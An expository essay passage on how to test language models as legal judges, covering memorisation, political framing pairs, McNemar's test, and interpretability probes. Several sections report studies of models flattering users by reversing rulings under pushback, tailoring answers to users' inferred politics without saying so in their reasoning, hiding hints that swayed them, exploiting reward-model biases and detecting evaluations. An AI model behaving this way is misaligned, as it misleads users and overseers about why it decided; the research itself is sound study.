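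A deeper objection is that even a perfectly repeatable method may measure the wrong thing. Grimmelmann and colleagues write that "there is no accessible source of ground truth for legal meaning". Researchers can check whether a model agrees with dictionaries, surveys or judges, but agreement with any of these doesn't show that the model is right about the law. For example, *Not ready for the bench* (2025) compares models' interpretations with human judgments and finds that the models are unstable and don't match people's judgments. It takes no position on whether ordinary meaning is a useful idea in law. The mismatch is evidence that the models are poor guides to how people use words, which is different from getting the law wrong.

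Court decisions are no better as a standard for correct answers. In June 2024 Adam Unikowsky, an appellate lawyer, reported that Claude had agreed with the US Supreme Court in 27 of the 37 cases it had decided so far that term, and that he often found Claude's analysis more persuasive than the Court's. Grimmelmann and colleagues point out that anyone who thinks Claude judges better than the Court can't use the Court's decisions to test Claude's accuracy, and needs a separate standard of good judging.

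Hiding a clause is a good answer to this objection when the question is what the parties to a contract intended. Contract lawyers broadly agree that interpretation should give the parties what they intended, and a term they negotiated and signed is excellent evidence of that. But whoever marks the answers still has to decide what the clause's exact words mean for the case. The hidden clause in the bottle contract let the manufacturer charge for bottles it was holding because of a forecast, if they had become obsolete or it had held them for more than three months. One answer option was that the tea company must pay because the manufacturer relied on its forecast, and another was that it must pay because the bottles had sat unsold for so long. The clause seems to require both. Arbel and Hoffman marked the forecast answer as correct, though they admit that the other is tempting and that the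 clause's grammar is awkward.

They also accept that their method is of little help when the parties disagreed and deliberately left the point open. There was no agreement to recover, so a court that fills the gap has to choose a winner on other grounds. These are the contract disputes that most resemble *Riggs*.

Arbel and Hoffman suggest extending the technique to wills, treaties, patents and perhaps statutes. An experimenter could easily hide a section of a statute and ask a model to restore it, but success would mainly show that the model can predict what legislatures enact. A model could probably restore the clause in the French code that barred killers from inheriting. New York's statute had no such clause to restore, and Landon and Earl drew opposite conclusions from its absence. Hiding a court's holding has a similar limitation, because the model's answer would be graded against whatever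 that court decided.

The objection is much weaker against the three-version experiment, which measures a change in rulings and doesn't require knowing the right ruling. If rulings for the courier fall from 90% to 30% when the precedent reverses, and the wording of the question is not responsible, the change of precedent affected the rulings. The experimenter needs a view about the right answer only to judge whether the 60-point change was too large or too small. For a clear rule, she can reasonably expect the rulings to reverse completely. In a hard case, competent lawyers disagree about how much the precedent should count, so nobody can say what the correct change is.

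### Cases the model already knows

Real court decisions are also flawed as test material because a model may have memorised their outcomes. In the three-version experiment, memorisation looks like a strong residual lean. A model that remembered *Riggs* might favour the daughters whether it was given the original law, the reversed law or no law, and an experimenter could wrongly conclude that it was biased against murderers. Memory can also interfere with the reversal. A model told that New York's courts had always let killers inherit might treat the statement as a mistake and apply the law it remembered. Its materials effect would then look small, even though it might readily follow unfamiliar law. Moving the dispute to an invented state should reduce this conflict.

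A simple check for memorisation is to give the model only the name of the case. If it can state the outcome, it has memorised that outcome. A correct ruling on the bare facts, without names, is weaker evidence of memorisation, because the model could also reach it from general expectations about similar cases.

It is safer to test a model on documents that appeared after its cutoff, the date its training data ends. For GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 the cutoff was August 2025, and companies filed 112 of Arbel and Hoffman's 119 contracts after that. The two models found 91.1% and 88.4% of the hidden terms in those 112, so memory of the documents can't explain their success. For the three original contracts, Arbel and Hoffman used exhibits from court records behind a paywall. They searched free archives and found only the exhibit with the bottle contract, which the models had the most trouble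 with. They also chose not to switch to newer models while writing, in case those had been trained on the contracts or on online discussion of the study.

A new document can still contain old text. Lawyers draft from templates, and a promissory note from 2026 may repeat wording that appears in thousands of earlier ones. This repetition could explain much of the models' 98% on promissory notes. New court rulings have a similar weakness, since a dispute that reaches a supreme court has usually produced years of lower-court opinions and commentary. Claude may not have seen the rulings in Unikowsky's 37 cases, but it could have read about many of the disputes. The problem also affects experiments that use European human-rights and US Supreme Court cases to test whether doctrine can bind a model.

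If only old cases are available, an experimenter can alter one so that the result the model remembers no longer fits. For *Riggs*, it might be enough to add a section to the wills statute providing that no crime by an heir affects his inheritance, though changing only the names would not be. An express rule would then support Gray's position, and a model that still ruled for the daughters might be relying on memory, on a strong aversion to murderers, or on Earl's view that the maxim about wrongdoers controls every statute. To narrow this down, the experimenter could put the same section into a case that no court has decided, in which a niece murders her aunt to inherit a shop. If the model lets the niece keep the shop but takes the farm from Elmer, memory is the most likely explanation.

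## Does the ruling stay the same when the political framing changes?

If an experimenter changes the law in a case file and the ruling changes too, the model responds to the law. She can also keep the law fixed and change which political side stands to win. If the ruling changes in that test, something other than the law has influenced it.

The idea comes from an older argument about human judges. In a lecture published in 1959, Columbia law professor Herbert Wechsler said that courts should decide constitutional cases on neutral principles, meaning reasons a judge would apply the same way whoever benefited. A judge fails this standard if she protects a demonstration because she likes its cause but would let the police break up an otherwise identical one for a cause she opposes.

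An experimenter can test whether a model meets Wechsler's demand by writing a framing pair, two versions of a case that are legally identical but differ in which political side benefits. Suppose a town forbids protesters to come within eight feet of anyone entering a building. In one version, the police remove opponents of abortion from a clinic door. In the other, they remove opponents of a war from the door of a military recruiting office. The protesters stand equally close, shout equally loudly and make the same argument about free speech. A model that follows neutral principles should rule for the protesters equally often in both versions.

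Making two versions legally identical is hard. A lawyer could argue that patients have a stronger claim to a clear doorway than people visiting a recruiter, and if she is right, different rulings may be correct. Anyone who writes a framing pair must decide which facts matter legally, as with the length of Elmer Palmer's prison sentence. One precaution is to show the pairs first to lawyers with different political views and drop any pair whose versions some of them would distinguish on legal grounds.

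### Water containers in the desert

In *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) tested 253 American state judges, 800 members of the public, and more than 200 each of lawyers and law students on two cases, each with two political framings. Every participant saw one version of each case and decided it as a judge would.

One case concerned a law against depositing junk or other debris in national wildlife preserves. The defendants had left 400 reusable water containers in the desert on the Mexican border. Half of the participants read that the defendants were aid workers who had left the water for people crossing the border illegally. The other half read that they were construction workers who meant to drink it themselves while building a border fence. The legal question was whether the containers counted as junk or debris.

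In the other case, a police officer had leaked confidential information without knowing that a statute made this a crime. The statute punished officials who "knowingly" violated the ban, but it was unclear whether they had to know the ban existed. The officer had warned a family planning centre that a job applicant belonged to a group on the opposite side of the abortion debate. The centre offered information about abortion in one version and counselled women against it in the other.

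Afterwards the participants rated statements about their values, such as whether a more equal distribution of wealth would make society better off. Kahan and colleagues used the ratings to test whether people with opposed values reacted differently to the two versions. The public did, and so did the students, though somewhat less. The judges' and lawyers' rulings showed no such pattern.

Even among the public, the effect was modest in the police officer's case. Kahan and colleagues report that when the centre offered information about abortion, 52% of one group and 53% of the opposed group found that he had broken the law. The groups diverged only when the centre counselled against abortion, and 60% of the more egalitarian group then found a violation.

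The judges disagreed about climate change and the legalisation of marijuana along much the same political lines as the public. Kahan and colleagues conclude that legal training and experience protect people from political bias, but only while they are reasoning about law.

That conclusion rests on two cases, and the judges largely agreed on how to decide them, so the cases were not very hard for these judges. Kahan and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Redding and Reppucci, in which judges' political commitments influenced their views on whether the death penalty was constitutional but not their rulings on evidence. Kahan and colleagues consider that experiment's design ambiguous, but Hart and Dworkin would both predict its results, because the constitutional question leaves much more room for moral judgement than a rule of evidence does.

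Another objection is that the two versions of the water-container case may differ legally as well as politically. The construction workers intended to come back and use the water, while the aid workers left it for strangers, so a lawyer might think the aid workers' containers were slightly more like abandoned property. Kahan and colleagues, who include a judge, considered this difference legally irrelevant. They are probably right, but the example shows how easily a change in political framing can introduce a legal difference too.

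Kahan and colleagues' result is not directly comparable with a test of a single model, because they looked for disagreement between judges with different values. If judges of every outlook had sympathised with the aid workers, this would not have counted as ideological bias. An experimenter testing one model is looking for any such difference between its rulings on the two versions. She can also give the same model both versions, whereas a human judge who saw both would guess the purpose of the experiment. The model will have no memory of the other version as long as each run starts from a fresh prompt.

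### How many disagreements would chance produce?

A model's rulings vary from run to run, so the two versions of a case will sometimes get different rulings even if the model has no political lean.

Suppose a model's usual ruling is the same in both versions, but it departs from that ruling at random in 10% of runs. If the experimenter runs each version once, the rulings disagree when exactly one of them is unusual, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%. In a test of 100 framing pairs, she should expect about 18 disagreements from a model with no bias, and any one of them would look like evidence of bias if quoted alone.

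Chance disagreements should favour each political side about equally often, so their direction is more informative than their number. Suppose that 100 pairs produce 30 disagreements. In 24 of them the liberal protesters win and the conservative ones lose, and in the other 6 the reverse happens. The net lean is 24 minus 6, or 18 points in favour of liberals. (It is a coincidence that chance disagreement also came to 18%.)

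McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, shows whether chance could explain such a lean. It uses only the disagreements:

(24 - 6)² / (24 + 6) = 324 / 30 = 10.8

For a model with no lean, this number would exceed 3.84 about one time in twenty and reach 10.8 only about one time in a thousand, so the experimenter can be fairly confident that the lean is real. If all the pairs were equally difficult, a model that ruled for liberal protesters 92% of the time and for conservative ones 74% would produce roughly these figures.

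A net lean of zero doesn't rule out bias. If the 30 disagreements had split 15 to 15, McNemar's statistic would be zero, but the model might still favour liberals in cases about protests and conservatives in cases about guns. To check, the experimenter can run the same version of each case twice and count how often the ruling changes. If it changes in 18% of cases, while the two versions disagree in 30%, the framing probably has some effect, even though it doesn't consistently help one side. Each pair also has to come from a separate dispute, because a hundred rewordings of one protest case mostly show how the model rules on that case.

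### Changing the order and the question

Models differ greatly in how often they repeat a ruling. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested 20 model set-ups on 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland that had divided the judges who heard them. Most set-ups came in pairs, with the same model run at a higher and a lower reasoning setting. When the prompt contained only the facts and the legal question, Magistral Small gave its more common ruling 71% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5, at its higher reasoning setting, 97%. By the arithmetic above, two runs would disagree up to 41% of the time for Magistral Small and up to 6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Twenty disagreements in 100 framing pairs would therefore be strong evidence of a framing effect for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but unremarkable for Magistral Small.

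Suttle and Lillis then added an argument for each party and reversed the order in which the prompt presented the parties. The order has no legal significance, so the two versions are like a framing pair without the political content. Reversing the order changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the model.

Two of the models show the difference between bias and instability. GPT-5 nano, at its lowest reasoning setting, was unstable. It changed its ruling in 58% of trials, but the changes favoured the party named first and the party named second about equally often. Mistral Small 3.2 changed its ruling in only 35% of trials, but it had a strong bias toward the party named second. The published figures imply that about nine in ten of its changes favoured that party.

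Suttle and Lillis conclude that order changed the rulings more often than the models' ordinary variation would. Their conclusion is convincing for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which changed its ruling in 18% of trials when chance would explain at most about 6%. It is less convincing for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which changed its ruling in 11%. At its higher reasoning setting, Gemini gave its usual ruling 92% of the time, so two runs could disagree in as many as 15% of cases even if order had no effect. The comparison is also rough because the runs that measured ordinary variation included no arguments.

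The form of the question can matter even more. *Not ready for the bench* tested 15 models on 138 insurance disputes, each presented in nine formats. Some formats made only tiny changes, such as replacing "yes or no" with "no or yes". Others asked whether the customer was *not* covered, or whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement. Only 9 of the 2,070 pairs of model and dispute produced the same judgement in all nine formats.

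Unanimity across nine formats is a strict standard, because a model with a random 10% chance of error in each format would meet it only 39% of the time. One format asked whether the model disagreed with the statement that the customer was not covered, and a model might fail this only because it mishandles double negatives. But 9 out of 2,070 is still extremely low. GPT-4, the most consistent of the 15 models, gave the same judgement in at least eight formats for about half of the disputes. All the models were older and lacked a reasoning mode, so these rates are a poor guide to current systems. The human participants answered in a single format, so it is unknown how people would have done with all nine.

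Jonathan Choi ran a narrower but more thorough test of 2,000 rewordings, in which some legal questions had stable answers and others didn't. According to *Not ready for the bench*, he found that the instability also depended on the model, how its developer had trained it, and how the experimenter converted its output into an answer. Someone testing framing pairs should therefore vary the format as well as the wording, making the same changes to both versions.

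### Two Supreme Court questions

In a 2024 simulation, Coan and Surden asked GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus two politically charged legal questions. They told each model to write as a Supreme Court justice applying the law as of 1 June 2022. The first question, from the abortion case *Dobbs*, was whether all bans on elective abortion before a fetus can survive outside the womb are unconstitutional. The second, from the Harvard admissions case, was whether to overrule *Grutter v. Bollinger*, a 2003 decision that let universities consider an applicant's race.

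Coan and Surden used four versions of the instructions, and the two models gave the same answers throughout.

| Method in the prompt | Are all such bans unconstitutional? | Overrule *Grutter*? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | No |
| Liberal, "living" constitution | Yes | No |
| Originalism, short description | No | Yes |
| Originalism, long description | Yes | Yes |

The last answer in the table is doubtful. In their discussion of the results, Coan and Surden write that the models followed precedent on both questions when given the long description, which would mean keeping *Grutter*.

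The method of interpretation is a legitimate legal input, so these prompts are not framing pairs. A model that changes its ruling when the prompt prescribes a different method may just be following instructions. The results with no prescribed method are more revealing, because both models reached the liberal result on both questions. Coan and Surden attribute this to a cautious tendency to follow precedent. The Supreme Court ruled the other way in both cases, so the models weren't repeating the outcomes. But in June 2022 the precedents favoured liberals on both questions, so a model with a liberal lean would have given the same answers as one that respected precedent. To separate the two explanations, Coan and Surden could have added a precedent that liberals dislike, such as *Citizens United*, the 2010 decision that freed corporations to spend money on election campaigns.

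The models' originalist answers on race are also suspicious. According to Coan and Surden, scholars fairly widely agree that affirmative action is consistent with the original meaning of the Fourteenth Amendment. But the models ruled against it when told to be originalists. Coan and Surden suggest that the models learned to associate originalism with political conservatism from their training data. If so, a judge who names a legal method in a prompt may also be giving the model a political cue. This remains a guess, because each prompt was answered only once.

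### Persuasion or sycophancy?

Both models also reversed their rulings whenever Coan and Surden replied with counterarguments. In the abortion case, they pointed out that the Constitution never mentions abortion and that lower courts had found the existing test confusing. They ended by telling the model to "rewrite your decision", which a model could easily take as an instruction to change the result. They also didn't try a weak counterargument for comparison, which would have helped to distinguish persuasion from sycophancy.

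Suttle and Lillis separated the two better. They first had each model rule on the facts alone. They then gave it an argument for the losing party, both in a fresh prompt with no sign of the earlier ruling and in a conversation as the user's reply to the model's own ruling. The table shows how often models changed their ruling, using the higher reasoning setting where there was a choice.

| Model | Argument in a fresh prompt | Argument as the user's reply |
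|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 55% |
| GPT-5.1 | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44% | 75% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 74% | 46% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 75% | 90% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely changed its ruling when given the argument alone, but changed it in more than half of the conversations. The legal content was the same, so the difference must come from the conversation, and Suttle and Lillis attribute it to sycophancy. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek V3.1 instead kept to a ruling more often when they could see that they had already made it. The reversals that Coan and Surden found in every case are therefore not typical of all newer models.

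A court normally hears from both sides, which leaves no single user for the model to agree with. Suttle and Lillis's main experiment reproduced this by having four models act as advocates and write arguments of up to 300 words for each side of the 15 appeals. The judge models then chose between opposing arguments by two different advocates. Each advocate appeared on either side at random, so over many trials an advocate should win about half the time if the quality of the arguments makes no difference.

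The advocate's strength made a large difference. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, the stronger one won between 63% and just over 90% of the time, depending on the judge. With the largest commercial models as judges, the range was 66% to 79%. The lowest figure came from GPT-5 nano at its lowest reasoning setting, which was so unstable that it probably couldn't tell strong arguments from weak ones.

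A judge should respond to good arguments, so some of this effect is desirable. Suttle and Lillis acknowledge that nobody knows how large it should be. They asked two law graduates to compare the advocates' arguments. Neither graduate ranked GPT-4o last, although the judge models consistently found it the least persuasive. This could mean the models respond to qualities lawyers don't care about. But the graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 comparisons, barely more than chance, so their opinions are a weak standard. Suttle and Lillis didn't test human judges on the same arguments, and human judges may be just as easily swayed by a skilled advocate.

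These results also show how a framing test could go wrong. If a model writes a separate brief for each group of protesters, and writes better ones for the side it is biased towards, the judge model may favour that side only because its brief is better. It is safer to write one brief and change only the protesters' cause and the building.

### When the model knows who is asking

A model may also adjust its answer to the politics of the person using it. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 450 invented disputes about American policy, such as the costs and benefits of stricter air-quality rules. The models read a short, balanced news item and commented on it.

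In some runs, the prompt described the user as belonging to one of nine political groups identified by the Pew Research Center, such as "Faith and Flag Conservatives". In others, it included a strongly worded opinion but no information about the user. Some runs had both and some had neither. A panel of three models, two of them among the 13 being tested, scored each comment from -10 (far left) to +10 (far right), so Fu and colleagues could measure how far each addition moved the score.

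Some models shifted more in response to an opinion, and others in response to a label. The size of a model's shift in response to one did not predict the size of its shift in response to the other. When the prompt included both, the shift was generally smaller than the sum of the two separate shifts.

The reaction to labels is more worrying for a court than agreement with a stated opinion, because the model must predict what the user wants to hear from a label alone. Commercial systems increasingly store facts about their users, so a judge's political background could affect an answer even if she never mentioned it in her question. A model might treat the two protests alike for an anonymous experimenter but not for a user whose stored profile identifies her as conservative. To detect this, the experimenter would have to repeat each framing pair with different user profiles.

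We don't know how far these results apply to rulings. Fu and colleagues asked for opinions, which may lead a model to take a political position, and supplied no statute or precedent that could have limited the answer. A model that adjusts a comment about air quality to suit a conservative user may still apply a clear rule correctly when deciding her case. The size of some shifts is also uncertain, because the scores from the three scoring models agreed only moderately.

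### A judge who always favours the state

Coan and Surden, Suttle and Lillis, and Fu and colleagues did not keep the law fixed while changing which political side would win. An experimenter could easily do this by giving Kahan and colleagues' two cases to a current model. But their article has been public for about ten years, and a model trained on it might recognise the cases as a test of bias and deliberately treat both versions alike. New disputes would be safer, and the experimenter would need many of them.

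Even a perfect score would not show that a model had considered the law. A model that always ruled for the state would let the police remove the protesters from both the clinic and the recruiting office, and it would do the same in every other pair. It would pass the test with no disagreements and no net lean.

*Not ready for the bench* found that, when asked the plainest yes-or-no question, six of the 15 models each gave the same answer in at least 127 of the 138 insurance disputes. The smallest Llama model decided that the customer was covered every time. It would look perfectly neutral in a test that compared, for example, customers who worked for an oil company with customers who worked for an environmental charity, because it would rule for both.

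Always favouring the state is a political position, and it helps whichever party controls the police and writes the laws. Comparing the two protests can't reveal this bias, because the state is on the same side in both. The experimenter could detect it by also reversing the law, as in the courier's case. If the model always favoured the state, the protesters would lose every run under either precedent. Suppose instead that, at both the clinic and the recruiting office, protesters win 90% of runs when the precedent favours them and 30% when it doesn't. Then the model responds to the law and, at least in this dispute, not to the protesters' politics.

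A model can pass both tests and still rely on its own values in a hard case. A framing pair for *Riggs* might make the murderer a union organiser in one version and a factory owner in the other. A model that let both inherit would agree with Gray, and one that disinherited both would agree with Earl. Both models would treat the organiser and the owner alike, so the pair could not show whether a model's preference for the statute's words or for the maxim came from the legal materials or from its training.

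## Do a model's stated reasons or its internal workings show what decided the case?

A model that rules that both the union organiser and the factory owner lose the farm will also write an opinion explaining why. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, often at greater length than the answer. If that reasoning recorded what produced the ruling, a court could search it for political leanings without running hundreds of paired cases. How much it reveals depends on its faithfulness, the degree to which the stated reasons are the ones that produced the answer.

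### Hints that change the answer

Faithfulness is hard to test because researchers usually don't know what produced a model's answer. So they add a possible cause themselves, by asking a question once without a hint and once with a hint that suggests a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the change, and faithful reasoning should include it.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, used this method in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), adding six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so length is not a sign of candour. Further training that rewarded correct answers improved the rates a little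 before they levelled off. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, summarises these results and repeats the experiment on other models.

Young tested 12 models with published weights on 498 questions, adding hints that pointed to wrong answers. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the hinted answer. Claude Sonnet 4 classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and it also varied with the kind of hint.

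| Hint | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

These rates depend heavily on the counting method. Under a looser method that accepted any mention of the professor, the rate for that hint was 97.3%. Apparently the reasoning often mentioned the professor's opinion but presented the answer as the result of independent analysis. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's experiment, almost twice its rate in the Anthropic study. Young attributes this partly to more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Some answers may also have changed by chance, in which case there was no influence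 to acknowledge.

By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young calls this suppression, but the models may have explained little because they were told to select one answer. A litigant would normally see only the final opinion, so faithful reasoning would not help her unless the court published it.

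An experimenter can compare a model's answers with and without a hint, but she can't remove a leaning acquired in training just by editing the prompt. A model may also be less likely to disclose an influence that seems legitimate. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A political leaning expressed as an argument about a statute's purpose looks like ordinary legal reasoning, so a model might well not identify it as political.

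### Political profiles and swapped authorities

In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) used cues more like those a court's system might encounter. In one example, a county board had to vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the prompt revealed whether the user was liberal or conservative. Some versions stated the user's views in a summary, while others left the model to infer them from material such as emails or browsing history. The information came either in the user's message or in a document the model appeared to have looked up.

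In all 15 models tested, the reasoning was less likely to mention a decision to tailor the answer to the user's views when the model had to infer those views. It was also less likely to mention such a decision when the views came from a document the model had looked up, by between 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 and 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close this gap. A system that looks up a judge's stored profile would also be getting her politics from a looked-up document.

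Some of the answers counted as unrecorded tailoring may have matched the user's politics by coincidence, since each dispute had only two predefined sides. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by using only disputes in which the same model had taken no firm position without the cue, but about half of the answers took the user's side, so many of the matches could be coincidences. If looked-up documents had less influence on the answers, coincidence could also explain part of the gap. Newer models won't necessarily be easier to check, since OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor.

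The most obvious claim to check in a legal opinion is that a particular authority led to the result. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) tested this in seven models by keeping the facts of each case, replacing the governing statute or precedent with an unrelated one, and reading each model's developing verdict from its internal numbers. When the models had to name the governing authority, they named the right one in at least two-thirds of their answers, and in some tests every time. But swapping the authority changed the verdict in only 30% to 77% of European human-rights and US Supreme Court cases, and at most 22% of the time on CaseHOLD, a set of multiple-choice questions about what cited cases decided.

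A correct citation is therefore poor evidence that the ruling depended on the cited law. The models may still have applied the law, just as a lawyer who found an unrelated statute in the file might disregard it, rely on her knowledge of the right one, and reach the same verdict. Reversing the precedent, as in the courier's case, would be a clearer test, because an unchanged ruling would be much harder to defend.

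Training can produce reasons that merely fit a known result. In *JPO* (2026), a system for predicting criminal judgments, one model wrote explanations for another to learn from. The first model saw the real judgment along with the case, and in early experiments it started from the judgment and argued backwards. *JPO* then required it to reason forwards from the facts. To test the second model, legal experts changed one decisive fact, such as the quantity of drugs, in each of 500 cases. The second model's predictions followed these changes more often when it had learned from explanations that reasoned forwards.

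The developers take this as evidence that the written reasoning drives the predictions. But a model could respond to the quantity of drugs directly and still write reasoning that made no difference to the outcome. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to edit the reasoning. Young describes work by Lanham and colleagues, who cut Claude models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes and found that the effect on the answer varied substantially between tasks. An experimenter could similarly insert a false statement into a draft ruling on the Palmer will, such as that the will had only one witness. If the model still upheld the will, its reasoning about the witnesses had probably not affected the decision.

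### Judges rationalise too

Human judges' opinions can be just as unfaithful, as the attitudinal model implies and the judges' silence about the defendant's character in the war-crimes appeal suggests. In the lecture described by the University of Chicago Law School, Posner said one obstacle to replacing judges with AI systems is that the systems' explanations are unreliable. But he thinks judges' public justifications are unreliable too, so this obstacle doesn't by itself show that human judges are better.

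However, people have long experience of what sways other people, so a lawyer who suspects that a judge pities a defendant or dislikes unions knows what to look for in the opinion. Models also respond to things that few lawyers would suspect, such as which party the prompt names first or whether it asks for "yes or no" or "no or yes". A model's hidden leaning could also affect every court that uses it, rather than only the cases one judge hears.

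In other ways, a model is easier to examine than a judge. A researcher can run the same case many times. With access to the model's weights, the researcher can also try to remove a political leaning and see whether the rulings change, which nobody can do with a judge.

### Finding a political direction

As a model reads a case file, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every fragment of text. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, has 32 layers, and each list contains 4,096 numbers. Each list defines a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, where moving in a certain direction may correspond to a change in meaning.

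A linear probe is a formula for reading such a meaning. It multiplies each number in the list by a weight and adds up the results. To find a political direction, the experimenter records the activations for texts labelled left-wing or right-wing, and adjusts the weights until right-wing texts score high and left-wing texts score low. If h is the list of activations and w is the list of weights, scaled to length 1, the score is w·h. The weights also define a direction, and she can change the activations along it while the model is running:

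steering: h + a·w

removal: h - (w·h)w

Here a sets how far the activations are pushed and in which direction. Suppose a toy model has two activations, with h = (2, 1) and w = (0.6, 0.8). The score is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Removal subtracts 2w, or (1.2, 1.6), and leaves (0.8, -0.6), which scores zero. The later layers then compute from these changed activations.

A probe alone can't show that politics affected a ruling. *Representation Without Control* (2026) explains that a model's activations can carry information that doesn't influence what the model does. A probe might score a labour case as left-wing only because the file mentions a union. The experimenter has evidence that the direction the probe found affected the rulings only if they change when she steers or removes it.

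Political perspective seems to correspond to directions of this kind. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) reports that earlier work found approximately linear political directions in models' activations. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) used 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress to find one in Llama 3.1 8B. Given one random tweet from each party, a probe at layer 18 scored the Republican one higher about 94% of the time. When Tam asked the model directly, it named the correct party for only 64% of tweets, so its activations contained more political information than its answers showed.

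Tam then steered the model on 150 unfinished sentences about contested issues. Given "Medicare for All would", the model wrote about comprehensive insurance for every American when steered left and about a "nightmare for taxpayers" when steered right. So the direction can affect what the model writes.

Some of the published examples contradict Tam's claim that the effects are systematic and predictable. The one closest to a constitutional question concerned adding seats to the Supreme Court. When pushed leftward, the model invented a quotation in which Barack Obama called adding seats a grave threat to democracy. When pushed rightward, it argued that a law creating a court of 13 justices would be constitutional. Democrats have generally favoured enlarging the Court more than Republicans have, so one would expect the opposite.

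Removing the direction didn't make the model neutral either. It then wrote a conservative sentence about Medicare for All and a left-leaning one about repealing Obamacare. Tam suggests that a single direction may not capture all of partisanship, and that later layers may restore what the experimenter removed. Removing several directions might help. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how to learn separate directions for different political dimensions from pairs of left-wing and right-wing statements.

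An experimenter who removes a political lean from a model's rulings by changing its internal activations may still not have found how the model represents politics. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that, at any one layer, infinitely many different directions in those activations have the same effect on a model's behaviour.

### Concepts the model hasn't written down

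A probe can find only what the experimenter has labelled. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues describe a more open-ended method, the Jacobian lens. They calculate how a tiny change in the activations at one layer would alter the chance of each word appearing at that point or later, and average the result over a thousand prompts. This gives each word in the model's vocabulary its own direction. Applying the lens to the activations from a new prompt produces a ranked list of words the model is disposed to use, including some it never writes.

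Some of those words reveal assessments that are missing from the output. In a model trained to exploit the biases of a reward model, the lens showed the words "reward" and "bias". In other tests, "fake" and "fictional" appeared when a model had detected that it was being evaluated, and removing those representations sometimes brought out hidden bad behaviour. A similar check on framing pairs could help show whether a model treats both versions alike only because it detects a test for bias.

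A list with no political words would prove little, though. Gurnee and colleagues describe the lens as approximate and incomplete. It mainly detects concepts that correspond to a single fragment of text, and most of a model's representations lie outside the set it picks out. According to Anthropic's summary, Claude could still speak fluently and recall simple facts when the researchers blocked that set. So if a model simply remembered the outcome of *Riggs*, the lens might not detect it. Finding a political word wouldn't show that politics decided the case either, since "union" could appear in any case about a union. As with a probe, the experimenter would have to remove the representation and see whether the ruling changed.

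### An experiment on rulings

No published study appears to have removed a political direction from a model and then tested its legal rulings. The closest work on law, Zhang and Ashley's *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (2026), looked in the activations of three small models for 26 factors that matter in trade-secret disputes, such as whether the owner had taken security measures. Their probes detected all 26 almost perfectly. But a program that only counted words and pairs of words did nearly as well, so the probes may have been detecting vocabulary. They also didn't change the activations, so their results can't show whether a model would use these factors to decide a case.

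The missing experiment would combine Tam's method with the tests of rulings. The experimenter would first learn a political direction from texts unrelated to courts, so that the probe picked up as little legal vocabulary as possible. She would then test the model with framing pairs to measure its political lean, reversed precedents to measure the materials effect, and clear cases to measure its legal accuracy. Finally, she would remove the direction and repeat the tests. If the lean worked through that direction, it should shrink, while the materials effect and the accuracy should stay about the same.

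Measuring the lean alone is not enough, because damaging a model can also make it look neutral. In the courier's case, the residual lean b was 0.68 and the materials effect m was 1.52. Suppose the facts favour neither side, so that b is entirely bias. Removing only the bias would reduce b to zero and leave m unchanged, and the courier would then win 82% of runs with a favourable precedent and 18% with the precedent reversed. If she won 60% and 50% instead, both b and m would have fallen to about 0.2, and the model would be less biased only because it had mostly stopped following precedent. Pushing the activations equally far in a random direction would help show whether any large disturbance had the same effect.

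Removing the direction might change who wins a hard case, and there would be no known correct answer to use in checking whether the new ruling was better law.

### Cruelty and fairness are legal concepts too

A larger obstacle is that the law shares many concepts with morality and politics. The Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids cruel and unusual punishments, and contract disputes can depend on whether someone acted fairly or in good faith. A model without a concept of cruelty might no longer be biased against harsh sentences, but it couldn't apply the Eighth Amendment.

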